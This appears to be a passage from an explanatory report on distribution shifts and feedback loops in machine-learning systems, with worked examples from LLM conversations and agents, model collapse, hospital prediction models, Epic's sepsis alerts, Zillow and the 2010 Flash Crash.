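A model can also make early errors by answering too soon. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. In one example, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages explain that he wants 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour and loses two every 15 minutes as they melt.

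Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models averaged 65% when they received an instruction in parts over several messages, compared with 90% when they received it all at once. The best conversations were only slightly worse than the best single-message answers, but results varied far more from one attempt to the next. The models often filled gaps in the instruction with assumptions, proposed a solution too early, and kept relying on it after new information had made it wrong.

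In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute Laban and colleagues' view that the models are unreliable. They argue that the models misunderstand what the user wants but have not lost any ability. Both explanations are compatible with a cascade, in which one wrong assumption shapes every later answer, but they imply different remedies. A misunderstanding calls for clarifying what the user wants rather than for a more capable model.

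Another option is to remove the model's earlier replies. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* cites a study in which removing all of them sometimes did not reduce the quality of a conversation. This would not suit a user who asks for a change to the previous draft.

### Evidence from agent tasks

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in a text-based world, WebShop simulates an online shop, and GAIA consists of general questions that can require web searches and other tools. Sinha and colleagues estimated that 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA resembled self-conditioning.

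These figures are much weaker evidence than the running-sum test. Sinha and colleagues looked for descriptions of agents that repeated earlier mistakes until they failed, and they acknowledge that deciding whether a step in these tasks is correct takes judgement. An agent stuck in a loop may be conditioning on its errors, but it may also have a bad plan or lack the skill to finish. Nobody replaced the mistakes with correct steps to see whether the agent would succeed.

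*Aegis* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It retested certain operations that had failed during agent tasks with GPT-4.1 and o3, and the model performed them correctly in isolation. This rules out a simple lack of ability in those cases, but it doesn't show whether the agent's own errors or just the amount of other information caused the failures. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

*AgentGym2* (2026) describes individual failures in which the error is easier to trace. One agent misread a data-analysis task without inspecting the dataset, and the mistake carried through to its final answer. Another started a search with a wrong answer from memory and, after several rounds, concluded that this answer met every condition.

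In tests on WebShop and a second web benchmark, *Sentry* (2026) found that keeping warnings about past failures in the context throughout a task did more harm than good on average. This is partly because the same sign can mean different things. When a WebShop page doesn't change after a click, the agent may be stuck or may have selected a product option.

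## Experiments and simulations of shifts passed between models

A language model on a long task mostly disturbs its own inputs. Other shifts pass from one model to another, because one model often supplies another's inputs or training data. In the earlier loan example, an update that made the income model worse also harmed the loan model that used its output. An update that improves the income model can also harm the loan model.

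### Improvements that make a system worse

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call it a self-defeating improvement when an upstream model gets a lower error on its own test, but a downstream model that uses its output does worse than before, even after the developer retrains the downstream model on the new output.

Training both models together could sometimes prevent this, but it is often impractical. The upstream model may belong to a cloud provider, or feed hundreds of other models with conflicting requirements.

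Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's error, beyond the lowest error possible, into three parts:

excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

- Upstream error is what would remain even with the best possible downstream model, because the upstream output lacks something the task needs. A model that separates cats from dogs might improve by representing all dogs alike, which would leave a classifier of dog breeds with nothing to work with.
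- Approximation error arises when the best rule for the new output is of a type that the downstream model can't represent. A classifier limited to straight boundaries will do worse if more accurate inputs require a curved one.
- Estimation error comes from limited training data. The downstream model could represent the best rule but needs more examples to find it.

A better upstream model can increase any of these. With two upstream models, the upstream error also depends on how well they complement each other. Suppose half of a bank's fraud involves cards and half involves transfers. One model catches all the card fraud, another catches all the transfer fraud, and a third combines their warnings and catches everything. After an update, the first model catches all the transfer fraud but only a fifth of the card fraud. Its catch rate rises from 50% to 60%, but the combined rate falls from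 100% to 60%. Retraining the third model can't recover the missing warnings.

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues used real driving photographs taken with pairs of cameras. The upstream model estimated disparity, which is how far each point moves between the left and right pictures. Dividing a constant by the disparity gives the distance, and downstream models used these distances to find cars and pedestrians. The old upstream model was trained to minimise errors in distance, and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. The average disparity error was 1.28 for the old model and 1.21 for the new one.

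The table gives average precision for locating objects in three dimensions, where higher is better. Wu and colleagues retrained the detectors for each upstream model.

| Detector and task | Old upstream model | New upstream model | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN, cars | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Frustum PointNet, cars | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Point-RCNN, pedestrians | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
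| Frustum PointNet, pedestrians | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |
| Point-RCNN, trained only on nearby pedestrians | 30.5 | 34.2 | 55.2 |
| Frustum PointNet, trained only on nearby pedestrians | 44.1 | 46.1 | 62.2 |

The car detectors probably did worse because most cars were far away, where the same upstream error in disparity moves an object further. If the constant is 400, an object with a disparity of 40 is 10 metres away, and misjudging the disparity as 39 moves it by only 26 centimetres. At a disparity of 8 the object is 50 metres away, and the same error of one moves it by 7 metres. The new model was better within 20 metres but worse beyond that.

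The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new model was better. But the training data also included distant pedestrians, whose outlines were noisier with the new model. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from training, the new model helped both detectors, so they attribute its earlier failure to do so to approximation or estimation error. Even then, Point-RCNN scored 34.2, slightly below the 34.4 it scored with the old model and the full training data.

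The photographs are real and the detectors are published designs, so the system resembles part of a self-driving car. It is more debatable whether the update counts as an improvement, since a team that tested the upstream model on distance, which the detectors need, might never have adopted it. The tables also have no margins of error, and the drop for cars is only about one point. However, using true disparities greatly improved every detector, so a large enough upstream improvement would still be worth having.

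### When a small model decides what a large one sees

"Cascade" also refers to a cost-saving design in which a small model answers the inputs it is confident about and passes the rest to a larger model. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) tests this design on degraded images. The degradation changes the images but not their correct labels, so it is a covariate shift for the small model. If the shift changes the small model's confidence, the large model receives a different selection of images.

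They used a small network and the larger ResNet-18 on two sets of small photographs, one with 10 categories and the other with 100. The small model kept an image if it gave its preferred label a probability of at least 70%. Extra training had taught it to be confident when right and uncertain when wrong. On clean images this worked well:

| Dataset | Small model alone | Cascade | Large model alone | Images passed on |
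|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 categories | 75.2% | 92.2% | 94.1% | 50.5% |
| 100 categories | 35.7% | 74.4% | 77.1% | 78.7% |

If r is the share of images passed on, then

cascade accuracy = (1 − r) × small model's accuracy on the images it keeps + r × large model's accuracy on the others

Accuracy can therefore fall because either model gets worse or because the wrong images are passed on. To measure the routing separately, Mitra and colleagues used a score that is 0 for random choices and 1 for ideal ones. With 10 categories, noise lowered the score from 0.69 to about 0.35. Under the mildest noise, the large model was still right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for the small one, but poor routing wasted much of this advantage. They estimate that better routing could have recovered about 19 percentage points of accuracy.

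That estimate is uncertain because the published accuracies are inconsistent. Even random routing between models with accuracies of 67% and 84% should give an accuracy between the two, but the cascade scored at most about 58% under noise. The 67% may come from the small model before its extra training.

With 100 categories, the strongest noise reduced both models' accuracy to below 10%. Better routing couldn't have helped much there, because the large model was no longer a useful fallback.

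Gradual deterioration had a different effect. Over sequences of 30 frames, with 10 categories, the cascade's accuracy dropped to between 80% and 85%. The small model became less accurate but more confident, so the share of images it passed on fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, when it should have risen. Its answers also changed less from frame to frame, so a developer who monitored only their stability would have thought the system was improving.

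The models are tiny by current standards, and Mitra and colleagues don't report how much results vary when training is repeated. They kept the threshold at the value used for clean images, although an operator could adjust it, as they plan to do. Their claim of a tenfold energy saving with 100 categories also looks wrong. If the large model processes 79% of the images, the cascade should use at least 79% of the energy that the large model would use alone. The same table also lists lower emissions for the cascade than for the small model alone, although the cascade includes the small model.

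### Training on a model's own labels

A model's output can also return as training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) describes a photo-tagging model trained on pictures from the internet. Some people tag new photos themselves and others let the model do it. The developer later collects all these tagged photos and trains the next version on them.

In their formal version, each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, and the developer retrains on everything collected so far. This is a restricted form of performative prediction because the model changes the data only by labelling some of it. The training labels drift away from the correct answers, which never change.

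Suppose two thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of photos are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. The most accurate rule is to label everyone a nurse. If a model labels an equal number of new photos this way and they are added to the dataset, 83% of the people in it will be labelled nurses. A model that labelled a random two thirds of the new photos as nurses would make more mistakes but keep the share at 67%.

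Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if the bias in a model's predictions always stays within some margin δ of the bias in its training data. "Bias" here can be any statistic, such as the share of people labelled as nurses. They prove that the model's bias then never departs from that of the human data by more than

δ × (m + k) / m

To derive the bound, let b be the model's long-run excess bias, and let f = k/(m + k) be the share of labels that come from models. The data then have an excess bias of fb, and training adds at most δ, so b ≤ fb + δ, which gives b ≤ δ/(1 − f). The initial error can therefore grow at most twofold if models supply half of the new labels, and at most fivefold if they supply 80%.

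The three experiments differ mainly in the size of δ:

- An image classifier had to label a dataset in which half the pictures showed dogs. With 80% of new labels coming from the model, the share it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over the whole experiment. Its accuracy improved by 1.6 points because it had more data.
- In pictures of activities associated with women, 70% of the people were women, but the first model labelled 90% as women. With δ at about 20 points, the bound allows any outcome. After 16 rounds the share had reached 97%, or 95% when people supplied half of the new labels.
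- A small language model, GPT-2, completed sentences. When it used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, the average number of quotation marks per output rose from 2.5 to 5.7. With nucleus sampling, which picks at random among likely words, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The human text averaged 0.1.

The beam-search result exceeded the bound, so a developer can't measure δ once and rely on that value. The result doesn't refute the theorem, because beam search isn't uniformly faithful and Taori and Hashimoto estimated δ from the first model alone. Deliberately overfitting GPT-2 cut the final number of quotation marks to 0.8, but it also made the text less coherent and increased copying from the training data.

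Taori and Hashimoto assume that human data never change, that models supply a constant share of new labels, and that every model output goes online. These assumptions simplify real feedback on the internet, where people choose which outputs to post and the models' share may grow quickly. Taori and Hashimoto also study one model at a time, although the internet contains output from many. Their condition is most useful for comparing methods, since the advantage of sampling over beam search probably doesn't depend on these details.

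### Model collapse

In *Data Feedback Loops*, people keep supplying new labels. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied models that each train on the previous model's output, without new labels from people. They call the result model collapse. Models first lose the rare cases in the original data. Later, their output bears little resemblance to those data and often varies much less.

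Sampling alone can make rare cases disappear. Suppose something occurs once in 1,000 cases, and each generation produces 1,000 examples to train the next. The chance that none of these examples includes it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Once it is missing, it can't come back. If this process continues long enough, only one type of example survives, even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Real models add further errors because they can't represent every distribution and their training is imperfect.

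Shumailov and colleagues also proved that variety disappears when each generation fits a normal curve to a fixed number of examples from the last. This happens even though each generation's estimate of the variance is right on average, because the errors multiply. If the variance rises by half in one generation and falls by half in the next, it ends at 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of its original value.

They then trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles and had each generation write the training text for the next. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The model's perplexity started at 115 and fell to 34 after training on real text. Later models trained only on generated text lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which probably means their perplexity rose by that much. If so, it was still well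 below 115, and they had learned something from the generated text. The samples got much worse, though. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

In Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, performance declined only slightly when each generation of models also trained on a random 10% of the original text. The experiment may overstate the collapse that would occur with ordinary sampled text, because the models generated text using beam search, which Taori and Hashimoto found to be far less stable than sampling.

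### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) objected that the old data doesn't have to be discarded. In their experiments, synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it, and collapse no longer occurred.

To see why this matters, suppose each "model" is just the average of its training data, and its output scatters around that average as widely as the real data do. Each generation produces a batch of the same size. Under replacement, each new batch adds as much expected squared error as the first. If batches accumulate, the tenth makes up only a tenth of the data, so it adds only a hundredth as much. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. The table gives the expected squared error relative to the first model's.

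| Training data | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| First real batch and all synthetic batches | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| The same, but 10% of each later batch is real | 1 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| Real data only | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Whether the second row shows a collapse depends on the definition. It does not by Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition, because the error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. By generation 100, the error in the second row is more than 160 times as large as with real data only, so the model has collapsed under this definition.

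Much of the dispute in 2025 and 2026 seems to come from this difference. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, and an argument that accumulation only delays it. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), other researchers have proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. But *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, claims that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. These claims can all be true, because a little real data may stop errors from growing without limit even if a little synthetic data stops them from shrinking as they otherwise would. In the third row of the table, for example, the error eventually falls but remains far above the error with real data only.

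Researchers agree more about what to do. A review from August 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and stresses that a large enough share of the data must be real. Shumailov and colleagues also want developers to preserve access to original data and to keep collecting text written by people. Researchers have not settled how much real data is enough.

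Pure replacement is unrealistic when developers can keep their old datasets. Accumulation is more realistic, but it leaves out any selection of the synthetic text. People may publish only the outputs they like, and developers may check generated data before using them. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies such checks as a remedy. Selection could remove errors, but it could also remove the rare cases that are first at risk in model collapse.

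### Hospital warnings that change the records

In hospitals, a model can damage its future training data by working as intended. When staff act on a warning and prevent the outcome, as in the earlier readmission example, the records link the warning signs to a good result. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) call this a label inversion. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, they simulated its effects with records of 130,000 intensive-care patients from two hospital systems.

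They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict deaths in one period, and simulated using it in the next. To represent deaths prevented by the model's warnings, they changed the recorded outcome from "died" to "survived" for a chosen share of the correctly flagged patients, then retrained the model. After every update they set the model to detect 90% of deaths and measured specificity, the share of survivors for whom it raised no alarm. When 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, specificity fell from 44% to 27% after one retraining. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the journal version reports a relative loss of 9% to 39% after one retraining.

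Successful warnings may not explain all of this, because the main simulations also assume neglect. Of the patients who the model correctly predicts will survive, 1% die because staff give them less attention. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model, then at the initial specificity, the 5% success rate prevents about 4.5 deaths and neglect causes about four. The deaths from neglect could harm the model's performance more than the prevented deaths, because the model must now raise alarms for patients who looked healthy in order to detect 90% of deaths.

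The results fit this explanation. Over all retrainings, average specificity was 60% without any intervention, 48% when 5% of warnings succeeded, and 41% when 50% did. The first increase in success lowered specificity by 12 points, while the much larger second increase lowered it by only 7 more. Vaid and colleagues maintain that retraining impairs models even without neglect, but their main figures don't isolate that effect.

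The harm can also spread to a different model. In a second simulation, a model warned of kidney injury, which can lead to death. Preventing the injury also prevented some deaths, so the records became less suitable for training a new model to predict death. When half of the correct warnings prevented the injury, the training data contained 185 fewer deaths than the original 1,074, and the new model's specificity was 54% instead of 63%.

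In a third simulation, both models ran at once, and acting on one model's prediction made the other's out of date. When staff acted on 10% of correct predictions, 118 of 23,053 kidney predictions became invalid. At 75%, 5,841 did. The number grew roughly with the square of the share acted on, since 7.5 times as much use led to about 50 times as many invalid predictions, although Vaid and colleagues call the growth exponential. The simulation probably overstates the problem because it treats any action as enough to invalidate the other prediction.

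The simulation uses real patients and their original outcomes, but it draws doctors' decisions and the effects of treatment at random. The loop also arises only if hospitals use the models and the models prevent deaths. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that few such models are in use and that there is little evidence that they improve patients' outcomes. The simulation therefore describes a risk for hospitals that adopt successful models more than it describes current practice.

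### What a retrained hospital model should predict

Suppose a model flags 100 patients and estimates their risk of death at 50%. Without extra care, 50 would die, but staff save 20 of those 50. The records show 30 deaths, so the original estimate looks too high, and a model retrained on these records would estimate 30%. This is correct if staff continue to respond as before, but dangerously low if the lower estimate leads them to provide less care.

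"Risk of death" can therefore mean either the risk with extra care or the risk without it. The two were equal while nobody acted on the model's warnings. As with the definition of death after heart transplants, collecting more records doesn't settle which meaning the hospital wants.

A model's predictions can also be self-fulfilling, in which case its accuracy can hide the harm it causes. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives a group of transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves an artificial lung for patients with at least a 10% chance. The group doesn't get the treatment, its members die, and the retrained model puts the group's chance at 0%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* makes the related point that a model can remain accurate while its use harms patients, and that a drop in its ability to distinguish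 high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign of benefit.

Vaid and colleagues tried giving the model a marker for patients whose warnings staff had acted on and, separately, removing those patients from the training data. Neither correction fully restored performance. Both require a record of which warnings changed a patient's care, and Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid urging health systems to start keeping one promptly.

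Balcarcel and colleagues prefer models that predict the outcome under a stated treatment, which would give separate predictions for extra care and ordinary care. The ideal data for such models come from randomised trials. With ordinary records, developers must assume they have measured everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

A hospital could also withhold the model's output for randomly selected patients and compare the predictions with their outcomes. This would measure the model's accuracy without the influence of its own warnings. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this is ethically difficult, because withholding warnings that doctors have come to rely on may put those patients at risk.

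## Observations of deployed systems

In their hospital simulations, Vaid and colleagues could set how often doctors acted on a warning, but nobody has this control in a working hospital. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* describes how the COVID-19 pandemic changed data collection, the mix of patients and doctors' decisions at about the same time. Observing a deployed system can show that a shift occurred and that harm followed, but it usually leaves several possible causes. Separating them requires correct labels from before and after the shift, or reversing one change while leaving the others in place.

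### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic, scores each hospital patient from 0 to 100. The score is meant to be the patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. The University of Michigan's hospitals send an alert at a score of 6, and many other hospitals use 5 or 6, according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

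In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020, counting at most one per patient per day. They aligned the hospitals' records by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
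| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations to make room, so many of the missing patients were people who rarely trigger alerts. Their absence raises the share of patients with an alert but can't raise the number of alerts. If the missing patients had been present and none had triggered an alert, the share would have been only 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The cancellations can therefore explain at most about 5 of the 11 percentage points by which the share rose between the first row and the third week after the first case.

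The timing also points to a second cause. Most of the fall in patient numbers was over by the second week. During the next two weeks, patient numbers fell by another 6% while alerts rose by 42%. The additional alerts most likely came from COVID-19 patients, who were often very ill. Wong and colleagues cite a finding that more than a quarter of the patients admitted in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died.

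Nurses at the University of Michigan reported more alerts than they could handle. The hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

### A changed mix of patients or a changed link

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) give two explanations for the decision in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to a medical journal. They attribute "spurious alerting" to changes in patients' demographics, and they state that the shift fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. They give no data for either. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the committee that switched the model off, co-wrote both the letter and the 24-hospital study, so the two are not independent accounts.

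The alert counts can't show whether the link between fever and sepsis changed, just as the bank's approvals couldn't show whether repayment changed. Unless Epic altered the model during those weeks, alerts would have risen by the same amount whether or not fever had become a poorer sign of sepsis. A change in the link would have altered the share of alerts that were correct, which Wong and colleagues did not measure.

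It is still plausible that the link between fever and bacterial sepsis changed. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients with a fever have bacterial sepsis. Then 200 feverish COVID-19 patients arrive, of whom 10 also have bacterial sepsis. The rate among all feverish patients drops from 30% to 13%, although it stays the same within each group. This is a Y|X shift for a model without COVID-19 status as an input and a covariate shift for a model with it, so the letter's two explanations may partly describe the same event. Adding a COVID-19 test result to the inputs wouldn't have solved the problem in April 2020, because a model developed before the pandemic had no COVID-19 patients in its training data.

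It is also unclear what should count as a correct alert. A severe viral infection can itself cause sepsis, but Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals designed their sepsis response around bacterial infections. An alert for a patient with severe COVID-19 could therefore correctly identify sepsis and still trigger the wrong response. Whether that alert is an error is a conceptual question that can't be settled by counting alerts, because it depends on which kind of sepsis the hospital wanted to detect.

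The model had performed badly even before the pandemic. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a test at a large academic hospital in which it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, meaning that it had a 63% chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without sepsis, compared with 50% for guessing. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* dates the test data to 2018 and 2019, but conflates the result with the later shift caused by the pandemic.

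Researchers can assess a deployed model more fully when they know each patient's outcome. *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* evaluates a model for patients with COVID-19 on 2,892 later admissions to the same six hospitals. Deaths and ventilator use had become much rarer. A smaller share of the model's warnings were correct, but it still ranked patients by risk nearly as well as before, except among younger people.

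Label shift would produce this pattern. Suppose a model flags 80% of the patients who will die and 10% of the others. If the death rate falls from 20% to 10%, the share of its warnings that are right falls from 67% to 47%. The AUROC stays the same because the distribution of scores within each group hasn't changed. Adjusting the predicted probabilities to the new death rate might then be enough.

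### Changes in records and definitions

Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse. Its hospital had switched to different data-management software, which recorded identical measurements slightly differently. When researchers modified the model's inputs to account for this, it worked with both programs. The success of that change is much stronger evidence of a cause than the coincidence of dates in the sepsis case.

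An improved laboratory test can also produce a Y|X shift. Older tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, were rarely positive except after a heart attack. Newer, more sensitive tests are positive in a variety of conditions, so a model trained on results from the older tests will overestimate the risk of a heart attack when a newer test is positive.

Payment rules can change what a diagnostic label means. After a US public insurer introduced new codes for sepsis, recorded diagnoses of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the reported death rate among these patients fell. An outbreak would be unlikely to cause both changes. Doctors had probably begun to record milder cases as sepsis, so a model trained on the old records would appear to miss many patients who would not previously have been recorded as having sepsis.

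Models can also depend on hospital routine more than their developers realise. The supplement cites a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order was more useful to a predictive model than the result. If a hospital starts ordering such a test for everyone, risk scores can change without any change in the patients.

### Recent field measurements

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) evaluates the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, though many alerts were still false. This range is far above the first version's 0.63, but the hospitals also differed, so the change in model may not explain all of the improvement.

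Performance also varied considerably between hospitals, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large with so many patients. The hospitals may have had different patients, kept different records or defined sepsis differently, but the range of scores is not enough to determine which of these mattered. Researchers with individual records and outcomes could apply the decomposition that Cai and colleagues developed for drops in accuracy.

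*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* notes that most clinical models have been tested only on past records, and that their performance in live use remains understudied.

One obstacle is the lack of reliable labels. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) points out that labels collected after deployment, when available at all, are often biased, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If the bank in the earlier examples refuses all lower earners, their repayment rate could rise from 20% to 80% without the bank's records showing it.

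### Zillow's house purchases

Selection may also help explain the failure of the house-buying business run by Zillow, a US property company. Zillow used a model to estimate house prices, bought houses and tried to resell them. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business after heavy losses, and blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. Commentators often cite the case as concept drift, which would mean that houses with the same features had begun to sell for less than the model predicted.

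A company that buys houses at the prices its model estimates can lose money through adverse selection, even if the model is right on average and the market never changes. Suppose half of its estimates are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. It offers each owner the estimated price, and the owners know what their houses are worth. Those with low offers refuse, so the company buys only the houses it has overvalued and loses $20,000 on each.

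Managers might also have bid above the model's estimates in order to grow, or repairs might have taken so long that the market weakened before the houses were ready. The size of the loss fits all of these explanations, and more than one could be true.

Detailed price data could help to distinguish concept drift, adverse selection and overbidding as explanations of Zillow's losses. Drift would make the estimates too high for houses in general, including those whose owners refused Zillow's offers. Adverse selection would make them too high for the houses Zillow bought and too low for those it didn't. Overbidding would appear as offers above the estimates. Without this evidence, concept drift is a plausible but unproven explanation.

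### The Flash Crash

The feedback was much faster on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and rebounded within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official account by staff of the US financial regulators CFTC and SEC, traces the crash to a trader who wanted to protect a holding of shares by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the S&P 500 share index.

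WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the trader used a program that sold contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the market was already under stress because of European debt. At first, other automated traders absorbed many of the sales. When other buyers became scarce, these traders began passing the same contracts rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

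According to the official report, as quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. The price fell by more than 5% in the last four and a half minutes.

A simple calculation shows how the feedback could get out of control. Suppose other business accounts for B contracts a minute, and each contract that the program sells changes hands n times within the minute. Then

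next minute's sales = 0.09 × (B + n × this minute's sales)

With n = 1, sales settle at about 10% of B. With n = 8, they settle at 32%. Once n exceeds about 11, they don't settle, and with n = 12 they grow by more than 8% every minute. This is the same rule as in the self-fulfilling house-price forecast, with 0.09n in place of k. The values of n are invented, but they illustrate how other traders' behaviour can make the program's rule unstable even when the rule stays the same.

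The program also relied on volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon much of it consisted of the same contracts being traded repeatedly. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report's warning that high volume is not necessarily a reliable sign of liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. In the terms of Franklin and colleagues, volume and liquidity were two features that normally occur together but no longer did.

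Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, then bought the cheap contracts and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that about 8,000 securities lost up to 15%, and that not everyone involved in trading found the official explanation convincing.

The regulators had detailed trading records, so the order of events is much better established than in the sepsis or Zillow cases. The records still can't show what would have happened without the large sale, or with a price limit on the seller's program. The market was nervous and might have fallen anyway. The program also followed a fixed rule that wasn't learned from data. The crash is therefore strong evidence that automated systems can amplify one another's effects, but only indirect evidence about machine-learning models.

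### Data problems that practitioners reported

Data problems in machine-learning projects can take years to appear, and they rarely leave a complete record. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States about work in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, such as health and conservation. They were looking for data cascades, compounding events that begin with a data problem and cause harm later. About 49 of the 53 practitioners (92%) reported them.

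The causes were often mundane. Google Research's summary describes rain or wind moving a camera, and a drop of oil or water spoiling data for a cancer model. Developers without expertise in a field discarded or "corrected" data they didn't understand. Drifts took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after deployment. They often began when a team trained its model on clean data and then used it in a messier setting.

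Some of these, such as the moved camera, are distribution shifts, but others, such as poor documentation, can do damage without any change in the data. The 92% therefore does not measure how common cascading shifts are.

The figure is also a share of people, and the share of projects or models affected could be much lower, since someone who has worked on ten projects may remember the one that went wrong. People may also blame the data for a failure that had another cause, which would make the figure too high. They may also overlook cascades, which Sambasivan and colleagues describe as invisible and delayed, and this would make it too low. Nobody can tell from the interviews which error is larger.

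Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that the cascades are often avoidable. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing similar projects with and without better data work. The interviews are more useful for showing how such problems start.

### Tracing a shift through a company's systems

Distribution shifts are hard to trace partly because each team sees only its own part of a system. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* proposes a shared map with views of the whole system, the inside of each subsystem and the outside world. Its example is a company that wants to keep customers from leaving. A data pipeline turns activity logs into features, one model predicts who is likely to leave, and staff use the predictions to decide whom to contact. A second model ranks special offers.

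Suppose the team in charge of the second model notices that its rankings have shifted. It could trace the change as follows:

1. In the view of the whole system, the team looks for the earliest output that changed for reasons of its own. If that is the decision about whom to contact, a new policy may have exposed the ranking model to different customers. If it is the activity features, the search moves to the data pipeline.
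2. In the view of the pipeline, the data engineers look for a fault. Errors in reading the raw logs, for example, would make customers seem less active than they are. If the raw activity counts have already changed when they enter the pipeline, the cause could also lie outside.
3. In the view of the outside world, data scientists look for an event that would change real behaviour. If a service outage kept customers away and is now over, the model may not need retraining.

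If no known event fits, the cause remains undetermined.

At each step, an attribution method must divide the shift among several possible sources. One option is to replace each old relationship with the new one in turn and measure the effect. Suppose half of the customers are young and use the service 20 days a month, while older customers use it 10 days, for an average of 15. Later only 30% are young and they use it 15 days, while older customers still use it 10, so the average falls to 11.5. The change in mix accounts for 2 days of the 3.5-day fall if it is made first, but only 1 if it is made second. Shapley values, from game theory, average over the possible orders and attribute 1.5 days to the mix of customers and 2 to young customers' behaviour.

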